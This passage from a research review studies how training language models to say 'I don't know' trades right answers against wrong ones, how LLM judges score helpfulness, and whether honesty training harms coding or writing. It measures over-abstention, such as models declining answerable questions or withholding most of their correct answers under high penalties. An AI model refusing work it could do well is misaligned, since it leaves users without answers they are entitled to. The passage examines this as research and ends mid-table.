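where $R$ and $W$ are the trained model's shares of right and wrong answers, and $R_0$ and $W_0$ are the untrained model's. The fraction is the price of abstaining by lottery, so the score is zero for a model that abstains at random and positive for one that does better. Here it makes a wrong answer cost twice what a right one is worth. Moving from the simple recipe to CRaFT gives up 10.6 points of right answers to avoid 12.0 points of wrong ones, a price of 0.88. A user who loses only half as much from an error as they gain from a right answer should prefer the simple recipe.

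### Comparing methods at equal coverage

Coverage is the share of questions a model answers. On MMLU, it is about 86% with the simple recipe and about 63% with CRaFT. Because CRaFT leads the model to answer fewer questions, we would expect fewer errors even if CRaFT were no better at identifying questions the model would get wrong. To see which method better selects the questions to leave unanswered, we have to compare them at the same coverage.

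CRaFT answers fewer questions than the simple recipe. A rough way to correct for this is to discard the simple recipe's answers at random until it also answers 63% of questions. About 47% of all questions would then get a right answer and 16% a wrong one. CRaFT's 53% and 10% are clearly better, so its extra abstentions are not random. A fairer comparison would use the simple recipe with a stricter standard for what counts as known, trained to abstain as often as CRaFT.

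In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model, on medical exam questions after replacing a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know", then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Wrong answers fell from 53% to 40% of all questions. But the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was only 49%, compared with 47% when it answered every question, so it had learned almost nothing about when to abstain.

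Some published results are easier to compare because the models answered a similar share of questions. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions and tested it on four question sets. Without access to documents, their ternary-reward model, TruthRL, answered 52% of questions on average, and a version fine-tuned to say "I don't know" to unknown questions answered 53%. The fine-tuned version was far worse at picking which questions to decline. It got 19.9% of all questions right and 33.5% wrong, while TruthRL got 31.0% right and 20.5% wrong.

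The difference was even larger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unlike anything in the training data. The fine-tuned model abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, whereas the untrained model solved 83% and TruthRL solved 85%. Abstention doesn't explain the whole drop, because a model that Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on answers that never included "I don't know" solved only 16%.

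A comparison in *Honesty over Accuracy* shows how results can mislead when models answer different shares of the problems. It tests the paper's own ternary-reward models against a model that gives a numerical confidence with each answer, with software discarding answers below a threshold. With a penalty of 5 for wrong answers, both approaches answered about 87% of a set of competition mathematics problems and got 82% and 81% of the problems right. At a penalty of 10, the ternary-reward model got 63% right and the other model 43%, but the ternary-reward model also answered 66% of the problems while the other answered 45%. A slightly lower confidence threshold might have closed much of that gap.

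### The price of extra caution

The clearest picture of the trade-off comes from training several copies of one model with different penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* does this with a 4-billion-parameter model on the harder levels of MATH, the competition problems just mentioned, and with a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | MATH: right | MATH: wrong | MATH: abstained | MedMCQA: right | MedMCQA: wrong | MedMCQA: abstained |
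|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | about 0% | about 0% | over 99% |

On MATH, raising the penalty for wrong answers from 0 to 1 nearly halves the errors and loses less than one percentage point of right answers, or about 0.17 right answers for each error avoided. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses 19 points of right answers to avoid 2.5 points of errors, or 7.6 right answers for each error avoided. The second increase is still worthwhile for a user who loses ten times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer, but it is a bad trade for almost everyone else.

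Even with a penalty of 1, the medical model loses more right answers for each wrong one it avoids. It gives up 18 points of right answers to avoid 28 points of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.65. With a penalty of 5, it withholds seven-eighths of its right answers. The model had much less knowledge to begin with, and at a penalty of 10 it should answer only when it is more than 91% sure. Even the most selective version that still answered a measurable number of questions was right on only 87% of those it attempted, so abstaining on nearly everything is close to the best strategy under that reward.

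*Honesty over Accuracy* also checks whether these abstentions were necessary by comparing them with the results of the copy trained without a penalty on the same questions. With a penalty of 1, the MATH model abstained most of the time on 154 of 2,538 problems. The no-penalty copy solved 34% of those, compared with 88.5% of the full set, so the model tended to abstain on harder problems, but about a third of the abstentions were avoidable. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained most of the time on 878 problems, and the no-penalty copy solved 75% of them.

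On MedMCQA, the corresponding figure for a penalty of 1 was 38%, but blind guessing among the four options would get 25%. If every answer from the no-penalty copy was either reliably correct or an even guess, only about 17% of its answers to the questions that the cautious copy declined were reliably correct. Some of the correct answers that a model gives up on a multiple-choice test are therefore lucky guesses, which a user could not have relied on.

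When one model abstains, another may still answer correctly. On MATH, *Honesty over Accuracy* tests a chain of four copies of a model, trained at penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1. Each problem goes first to the most cautious copy and passes to the next whenever a copy abstains. The chain got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong. It got as many right as the no-penalty copy, with 40% fewer errors, and used about 1.5 model calls per problem. However, the developer has to train and run four models.

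Other groups have also found that as a model abstains more, it gives up more right answers for each wrong answer it avoids. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0, their model's right answers fell by about 1 point and its wrong answers by 7.5 points. Raising the reward again, to 0.5, reduced right answers by another 6 points and wrong answers by less than 4.

In Jha and colleagues' tests on MedMCQA, the same reward had very different effects on two models:

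| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite initially answered just under half of the questions correctly. Abstaining earned a reward of 0, while answering every question would have lost it points, so its heavy abstention is unsurprising. Qwen initially answered 67.5% correctly, so it had more to gain from answering.

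Training looks worse when the comparison is with untrained Qwen. When Jha and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option without any training, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training with a reward of 0 left the errors at 27% and lowered the right answers to 56%, which would mean that the extra abstentions replaced only right answers. However, the test had only about 100 questions, so these differences could be partly chance.

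### Choosing the starting point

The cost of abstention training also depends on what the developer would have done instead. Wei and colleagues report the untrained model, a model trained with a plain right-or-wrong reward, and TruthRL side by side. These are the averages for Llama over the four question sets:

| Model | No documents: right | No documents: wrong | With documents: right | With documents: wrong |
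|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

TruthRL's share of right answers is about one point lower than the untrained model's without documents and almost seven points higher with them. This comparison understates how many right answers are lost to abstention, because reinforcement learning also makes the model better at finding answers. The right-or-wrong version shows how much better the model could have become. TruthRL's share of right answers is 5.7 points lower than that version's without documents and 7.8 points lower with them.

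The larger figures are the better estimate of how many correct answers are lost to abstention itself, because the two trained models differ mainly in their reward. These losses are still small compared with the number of wrong answers avoided. TruthRL avoids 43 points of wrong answers without documents and 29 points with them, so it loses between 0.13 and 0.27 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoids.

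*TIAR* is meant to improve on TruthRL by rewarding abstention more on hard questions. The paper tests both methods on AbstentionBench, a collection of question sets in which some questions have no proper answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on F1 in 17 of 31 sets and on accuracy in 11 of 24. Their average accuracy was almost the same, at 72.6% and 72.7%.

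The results are close to a tie. TIAR's F1 is two points higher on one set, but the published percentages are consistent with a difference of one mistaken abstention. Each method's results also come from a single training run. AbstentionBench doesn't measure over-abstention exactly, because F1 counts declining an answerable question as a mistake even when the model would have got it wrong.

### Abstention in deployed models

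Some tests now count abstentions separately, so laboratories can report them. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. In its first results, the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may use their extra thinking to recognise what they don't know.

In the SimpleQA results from *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 48% of the questions and was right on 46% of those, or 22 right answers and 26 wrong ones per 100 questions. Randomly discarding the older o4-mini's answers until it reached the same coverage would leave about 12 right and 36 wrong per 100.

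So gpt-5-thinking-mini did far better than it would have by declining questions at random, though it may also have known different facts. The published figures don't show how many right answers it withheld. To measure that, OpenAI would have to report how the model does when it must answer the 52% of questions it declined.

*TIAR* includes an outside test of three commercial models from late 2025. One of its question sets, FreshQA, mixes answerable questions with others where the model should abstain because its information may be out of date. The published percentages fit a sample of 44 answerable questions and 56 that called for abstention, which gives these counts:

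| Model | Declined when it should (of 56) | Declined an answerable question (of 44) | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 12 | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 6 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 11 | 0 | 82% |

The most cautious model abstained on more outdated questions than the other two, but also on more answerable ones. Gemini 3 answered every answerable question, but it also answered 45 on which it should have abstained. The table covers only 100 questions and three models of differing knowledge, so it isn't enough to rank the companies' training methods. It does show that commercial models released within months of each other differed greatly in how often they withheld good answers and how often they gave bad ones.

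## How does an LLM judge turn helpfulness into a score?

A program can check whether an answer about when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened contains "1932", but it can't check whether a shortened email to a landlord, a summary or a story is good, because thousands of different versions would do. Older automatic measures count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, so they give lower scores to good summaries that use different words.

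People can judge such work, but this is slow and expensive. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues paid graduate students $20 to judge 20 questions. Yang and colleagues' helpfulness test has 1,320 prompts, so at that rate a single human rating of every answer from three models would cost about $4,000. Zheng and colleagues proposed using a strong language model as the judge instead, and tried this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, roleplay and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A.

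### Grading one answer at a time

In single grading, the judge receives a user's request, one answer and a set of instructions. Zheng and colleagues instruct it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10, and software averages the ratings over all prompts.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 and Auto-J grade their models this way. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter model built for judging, and *FairJudge* (2026) lists it among judges that work from explicit criteria. The prompts cover 55 kinds of task, from song lyrics and job applications to code correction, with 24 prompts for each.

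Single grading needs only one call to the judge per answer, but it can miss small differences. Two stories can both get an 8 even if one is slightly better.

### Choosing between two answers

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used this method on models trained to list their doubtful claims after an answer. The judge, GPT-4o, compared each model's answers with those of one fixed reference model.

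Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Wu and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped. If a model wins once and ties once, they count a win. If each model wins once, they count a tie. The final score is

$$\text{score} = \text{win rate} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tie rate}$$

Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which a model must win in both orders and any inconsistent pair of verdicts counts as a tie. Suppose a judge compares a model with the reference on ten prompts:

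| Verdicts in the two orders | Prompts | Wu and colleagues' rule | Zheng and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 3 | Win | Win |
| Win, tie | 2 | Win | Tie |
| Win, loss | 2 | Tie | Tie |
| Tie, tie | 1 | Tie | Tie |
| Loss, loss | 2 | Loss | Loss |

With each tie counted as half a win, the first rule gives five wins and three ties, for a score of 50% + 15% = 65%. The second gives three wins and five ties, for 30% + 25% = 55%. Both scores come from the same verdicts, so win rates from two papers aren't comparable unless the papers break ties in the same way.

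The score also depends on the reference the model is compared with. A score of 50% means the judge favors the model and the reference equally. If the reference is so strong that the model loses on nearly every prompt before and after honesty training, the score will hardly change even if the training made the model less helpful. Comparing the two versions of the model directly avoids this problem.

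### The instructions define helpfulness

Wu and colleagues adapted the MT-Bench instructions by removing accuracy from the criteria and telling the judge to ignore correctness. Suppose a user asks for a short history of a bridge. One model gives six facts, two of them false, and another gives only the four true ones. A judge that ignores correctness will tend to rate the first answer higher because it has more detail, and will give the second no credit for leaving out the two errors.

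In the break-even calculation, $c$ is the harm a wrong answer does to the user. A judge that gives false details as much credit as true ones effectively sets $c$ to −1, so making something up always raises the score. Wu and colleagues scored helpfulness this way because they measured truthfulness separately, as the share of atomic claims (single checkable statements) that a fact-checking model confirmed. Separating the two measures shows how helpfulness changes with truthfulness, but a fall in this kind of helpfulness score doesn't mean users are worse off.

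An LLM judge asked to consider accuracy can still miss errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was shown misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a solution it had written beforehand cut them to 3.

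A small detail in the instructions can also distort a score. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges' ratings of news summaries with those of experts. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. One possible reason is that the judges were instructed to look for formatting problems, and every summary was in lower case.

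### Position, length and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked LLM judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. The instructions told the judges to avoid position bias, but GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time and favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases. An early Claude model favoured the first answer in 75% of cases.

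Position bias was strongest on tasks where judges are most needed, such as writing. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 42% of the time on writing questions, compared with 86% on mathematics and coding. The bias was smaller when the models differed more in quality. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time. Versions of a model before and after honesty training are usually close in quality, so position bias is likely to be large. Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of coming first, but it turns many verdicts into ties and pulls the score towards 50%.

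To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in 2.

The usual correction is a length-controlled win rate, introduced by *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) for a test in which a judge compares models with a fixed baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression, a formula for predicting the chance $P$ that the judge prefers a model's answer. In simplified form,

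$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = m + q + b\,\Delta$$

where $m$ depends on the model, $q$ on the request and $\Delta$ on the difference in length. The corrected win rate is the average of $P$ with $\Delta$ set to zero. If $m + q$ is 0 and the extra length adds 0.5, the judge prefers the longer answer 62% of the time, and the correction brings this back to 50%. The correction raised the test's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

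Correcting for length doesn't remove its effect entirely. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that just asking one model for shorter or longer answers moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The correction can also hide real harm. If honesty training makes a model leave half the content out of a summary, the summary will be shorter, and adjusting for length may remove some of the penalty for the missing content.

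The evidence that LLM judges favor their own answers is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favor its own. Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to determine whether the models were biased toward themselves. In a more recent test of misconduct by AI agents, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), letting models judge their own runs would have changed 6 of 318 classifications and none of the rankings.

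Researchers can guard against self-preference by not letting a model judge itself, by using several judges, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes, or by checking a sample with a judge from another company, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). In a before-and-after comparison, self-preference should mostly cancel, because both versions of the model are about equally related to the judge. Length bias doesn't cancel if the training changes how much the model writes. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) documents a bias against expressed doubt, which doesn't cancel either, since honesty training can change how often a model expresses doubt.

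### Why one judge gives 5.6 and another 8.6

Auto-J gave the answers from Yang and colleagues' untrained model an average score of 5.56, while GPT-4 gave the same answers 8.62. (Their breakdown by task lists Auto-J's overall average as 5.26, but this looks like a misprint, since the task averages combine to about 5.55.) The two judges may not disagree much about how good the answers are, because a 1-to-10 scale without descriptions doesn't define what an 8 means, and each model uses the scale differently. Zheng and colleagues warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes.

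A high average can create a ceiling effect. GPT-4 gave the untrained model an average of 9.31 for creative writing, which leaves little room to separate good stories from excellent ones. If both already get a 9, training could turn excellent stories into good ones without changing the score.

Auto-J's scores are instead compressed. Its averages for the seven groups of tasks run from 4.59 to 5.78, while GPT-4's run from 6.11 to 9.31, a range about 2.7 times as wide. If this difference reflects how the judges use their scales, a 0.1-point drop in Auto-J's score could be equivalent to a 0.27-point drop in GPT-4's. Dividing each change by the standard deviation of that judge's scores would make the changes easier to compare.

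### How often judges agree with people

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the comparisons where neither declared a tie, while two experts agreed on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% when two models were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

Random errors by the judge make a real loss look smaller. Suppose people would prefer the honesty-trained model's answer in a share $w$ of comparisons, and the judge matches their choice with probability $a$. If its mistakes are random and there are no ties, the measured win rate is

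$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

With $w$ at 40% and $a$ at 70%, the judge reports 46%. A ten-point deficit has shrunk to four.

The most detailed recent measurements of how well LLM judges agree with people concern programming. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) covers summaries of Python programs and commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes. It compares each judge with the median human rating, and each person with the median of the other raters. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

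| What the judge rated | A person | Best judge from the original study | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summary: content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Code summary: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Code summary: fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
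| Readability of code | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Every judge in the table falls below the human figure, and the newer judges do no better overall than the older ones. Judges sometimes appear to beat people on the items that people dispute most, largely because of how those items were selected. When He and colleagues put a held-out human rater in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person showed a similar lead.

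*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that LLM judges matched the majority human preference on 71.5% to 84.2% of pairs of ordinary summaries, depending on the judge and the quality being rated. *Beyond One Path* (2026) reports 84% pairwise agreement on creative work by AI agents, with the weakest agreement on originality. Judges do best when the question has a fairly definite answer. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge agreed with people about whether the sentiment was right on 99% of texts, but agreed about fluency on only 73%.

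Judges can also be too generous. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes 176 cases where people rated the link between an instruction and the text that followed as weak, while the judge rated it as strong. In a typical case, the instruction was "Explain a belief" and the text only explained what a belief is. A judge like this could fail to detect that a model has become worse at doing what the user wants.

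All these figures depend on which people the researchers ask. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the other crowdworkers, so they weren't rating at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

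### What a sound comparison needs

Both versions of a model should answer the same prompts, and the analysis should use the difference in score on each prompt. Some prompts are hard for any model, and subtracting removes much of that variation. If the scores before and after training have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the average difference over $n$ prompts is

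$$\text{standard error} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Suppose each set of scores has a standard deviation $s$ of 1.5 points, and the two sets have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.6. With all 1,320 of Yang and colleagues' prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference in mean scores is about ±0.07 points. With only their 72 summarising prompts, it is about ±0.31, so an apparent loss of 0.2 points in summarising could easily be due to chance. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would widen these margins to ±0.11 and ±0.49. For a win rate over 500 prompts, the margin can be as large as ±4.4 percentage points.

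Researchers can estimate the uncertainty in a result without a formula by using a bootstrap, as He and colleagues do. They draw a new set of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this 2,000 times. The variation shows how much the result depends on which prompts were in the test, but not how much it would differ between training runs. Measuring that requires training the model more than once.

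Subtracting one version's helpfulness score from the other's cancels the judge's error only if that error is the same for both. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that the gap between one judge's scores and human scores can differ considerably from model to model. Comparing the judge's scores with human ratings on a sample of answers from both versions would show whether the error is the same.

The comparison also needs a control model, fine-tuned on similar data but without abstention or expressions of doubt. Fine-tuning can damage a model even when it doesn't teach abstention, as Wei and colleagues' results on school mathematics showed. Suppose the original model scores 8.0 before any fine-tuning, the control scores 7.7 and the honesty-trained model scores 7.6. Teaching honesty then accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.4-point loss.

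Yang and colleagues used the same prompts before and after training, but published average scores without error bars. They had trained a suitable control for their trivia tests but left it out of the helpfulness test. Wu and colleagues did include a control, trained on the same data without the lists of doubtful claims. They compared the two versions with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether gains or losses dominate. One p-value they report for a related comparison is exactly $1/2^{16}$, the smallest that a one-sided test on sixteen pairs can give, so their pairs were probably averages for whole models rather than scores on single prompts. With so few pairs, a test can easily miss a modest loss, so "no significant difference" should be reported with a margin of error.

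## Do summarising, coding, rewriting and creative writing get worse?

Any side effects of honesty training should show up in tasks that don't depend on remembering facts, such as shortening an email or fixing a program. Yang and colleagues tested this most directly. They trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model to abstain on trivia questions, then gave it everyday writing, editing and coding tasks.

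### Scores before and after training

The test set, Eval-P⁻, comes from a larger public collection of requests meant to reflect what people want from an assistant. Yang and colleagues left out exam questions and kept 55 kinds of task that have little in common with trivia. Each kind has 24 requests, for a total of 1,320, and the tasks fall into seven groups. The code group covers writing, simplifying, explaining, correcting and translating programs. Rewriting includes simplifying, polishing and paraphrasing text. Functional writing ranges from recipes to legal documents, and general communication from planning and advice to small talk. Language tasks include translation, classification and picking out keywords.

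Three versions of the model answered every request: the original, CONFIDENCE-VERB (trained to open its answers with a phrase of doubt or certainty) and MULTISAMPLE (the most cautious version). GPT-4 and Auto-J graded each answer from 1 to 10:

| Task group | Requests | GPT-4: original | GPT-4: CONFIDENCE-VERB | GPT-4: MULTISAMPLE | Auto-J: original | Auto-J: CONFIDENCE-VERB | Auto-J: MULTISAMPLE |
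|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 72 | 8.73 | 8.86 | 8.83 | 5.61 | 5.56 | 5.53 |
| Code | 120 | 6.11 | 5.70 | 5.69 | 4.59 | 4.52 | 4.61 |
| Rewriting | 120 | 8.65 | 8.81 | 8.55 | 5.67 | 5.70 | 5.49 |
| Creative writing | 216 | 9.31 | 9.26 | 9.17 | 5.57 | 5.62 | 5.56 |
| Functional writing | 240 | 9.17 | 9.34 | 9.14 | 5.74 | 5.68 | 5.68 |
| General communication | 288 | 9.18 | 9.21 | 9.21 | 5.78 | 5.81 | 5.72 |
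| Language tasks | 264 | 8.05 | 7.95 | 8.06 | 5.45 | 5.37 | 5.47 |
| All requests | 1,320 | 8.62 | 8.61 | 8.56 | 5.56 | 5.54 | 5.52 |

The overall averages barely moved, and Yang and colleagues conclude that honesty training has no significant impact on helpfulness. The apparent misprint in Auto-J's overall average for the original model also affects the two trained models. All three averages are exactly 0.30 lower in the breakdown by task than in the main results, so the differences between the models are the same in both.

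### How large a loss could the test have missed?

If the standard deviation is 1.5 points and the correlation is 0.6, as assumed earlier, the margin of error over all 1,320 requests is about 0.07 points. MULTISAMPLE's score fell by 0.06 on GPT-4's scale, which is consistent with no loss or with a loss of up to about 0.13 points (1.5% of the original score).

A ceiling effect weakens this reassurance. GPT-4 gave the original model more than 9 out of 10 on average for creative writing, functional writing and general communication, which make up 56% of the requests. Auto-J's scores were much further from the top of its scale and also barely changed, so a large general decline is unlikely.

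An overall average can still hide a loss in one kind of work. For CONFIDENCE-VERB, GPT-4's code score fell by 0.41 points. Because code makes up only one request in eleven, this lowered the overall average by only 0.04, and gains elsewhere, mostly in functional writing, offset nearly all of that.

### Did the model get worse at coding?

The fall in code is by far the largest change in GPT-4's scores, so it deserves a closer look. Suppose the change in score from one code request to the next has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. With 120 requests, the fall for CONFIDENCE-VERB, measured in standard errors, is

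$$\frac{0.41}{2.5/\sqrt{120}} \approx 1.8$$

Chance alone would produce a change at least this large about 7% of the time. The table contains 28 comparisons (seven task groups, two trained models and two judges), so we should expect one or two such changes even if training did nothing. The fall might be worth following up if code were the only thing tested. After a standard correction for multiple comparisons, it would have to be about 0.7 points to be statistically significant.

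This conclusion depends on the assumed standard deviation of 2.5. Under the milder assumptions used for the overall average, the standard deviation of the changes would be only 1.3, and the same fall would be 3.3 standard errors, enough to remain significant after the correction. For code, 2.5 is more plausible, because a program that fails may get a 2 and one that works a 9, and an average near 6 suggests a mixture of the two. Settling the question would require the individual scores.

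Both trained models' scores fell by about the same amount, but this is weaker evidence than two independent results would be, because both comparisons use the same scores for the original model. If the original model happened to do unusually well on these 120 requests, both falls are overestimates. Assuming chance variation is equal and independent across the three sets of scores, the average of the two falls is about 2.1 standard errors.

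Auto-J's code scores offer little support, falling by 0.07 for CONFIDENCE-VERB and rising by 0.02 for MULTISAMPLE. Auto-J's averages are closer together than GPT-4's, so a comparable fall would be about 0.15 on its scale. Both judges graded the programs by reading them, but running them would have been a better test of whether they still worked.

### Summaries, rewriting and stories

GPT-4 scored the two models' summaries 0.13 and 0.10 points higher after trivia training, but with only 72 requests, the margin of error is about 0.31 points under the milder assumptions. Auto-J scored both models slightly lower. There is no good evidence that the training made the summaries better or worse.

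Both judges scored CONFIDENCE-VERB a little higher than the original model on rewriting, but scored MULTISAMPLE lower. MULTISAMPLE's fall of 0.18 is the largest change in Auto-J's scores. If we stretch Auto-J's scale to match the spread of GPT-4's, that fall would be about half a point, slightly more than the fall GPT-4 recorded for coding. But GPT-4 recorded a fall of only 0.10 for rewriting. There is therefore about as much evidence that MULTISAMPLE damaged rewriting as that it damaged coding, and it isn't strong in either case.

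In creative writing, the two trained models' scores fell by 0.05 and 0.14 points with GPT-4 as the judge. With Auto-J as the judge, the first model's score rose by 0.05 and the second's fell by 0.01. Across all seven task groups and both models, the judges agreed on the direction of the change in 8 of 14 cases, about what we'd expect by chance. Of the 28 scores, 16 fell and 12 rose. Most of the differences between task groups are probably noise.

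### Limits of the design

Yang and colleagues left the training instruction that it was fine to admit not knowing out of the helpfulness test, because the tasks had different requirements. The test therefore can't rule out that an application might get more refusals if it includes such an instruction with every request.

The training was also light. CONFIDENCE-VERB went through 8,000 examples twice in batches of eight, or about 2,000 updates. MULTISAMPLE went through its 80,000 examples once, or about 10,000 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was only one millionth. Both judges gave MULTISAMPLE the lowest overall score. The extra updates may have made it less helpful, but its harsher training examples or chance could also explain such a small gap.

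The scores hardly changed, but the lack of a fine-tuned control still matters because two effects could cancel out. If extra practice at following questions closely improved the model's emails by 0.1 points and learning to apologise made them 0.1 points worse, the score would stay the same. A developer with different training data could still find that learning to apologise makes the emails worse overall.

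An average also doesn't show what went wrong. MULTISAMPLE's 0.06-point fall could come entirely from about ten outright refusals among the 1,320 requests, each graded 1 instead of 8.6, or from slightly weaker prose in every answer. Counting the apologies in the answers would show which happened.

Finally, the test covers one model from 2023 and two ways of training it. Yang and colleagues also trained 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions, but reported only how those versions performed on trivia.

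### Few later studies test general requests

Researchers have rarely repeated this kind of test. Ni and colleagues froze the original parameters to protect their models' other abilities, then tested the models on factual questions and MMLU. Freezing the parameters may well preserve a model's ability to write emails and stories, but they didn't test this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models a small reward for saying "I don't know". They tested the models on short- and long-form factual questions and competition mathematics, but not on everyday writing or editing.

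*When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares systems trained separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. It reports AlpacaEval win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. Five of the six honesty-trained systems with a reported win rate won between 81% and 87% of the time. The exception was the honesty version of a system called H³Fusion, which won only 6.8% of the time, against 66.5% for its helpfulness version.

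These figures are weak evidence about abstention, because Kashyap and colleagues define honesty as giving true and informative answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The comparison also has no plain untrained model as a baseline for measuring a loss. The large gap between systems suggests that H³Fusion's poor result came from something about that system rather than from honesty in general.

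### A reward for answers without errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) come closest to a modern repeat in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Software retrieves passages from the web for each answer, and another model checks the answer for contradictions with them. The answer earns 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise.

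"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores as well as a correct answer. The larger model rarely abstained before training, but afterwards, when told to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it declined to answer 55% of the questions in PopQA, a factual test. The method therefore teaches the model to abstain, although the model also learns to leave errors out of longer answers.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another test in which an LLM judge compares answers to open-ended requests. They also trained models with two other rewards. One was a judge's rating of the answer's general quality. The other rose with the share of the answer's claims that had support, as measured by VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence for each.

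| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | AlpacaEval, 4B | Arena-Hard, 4B |
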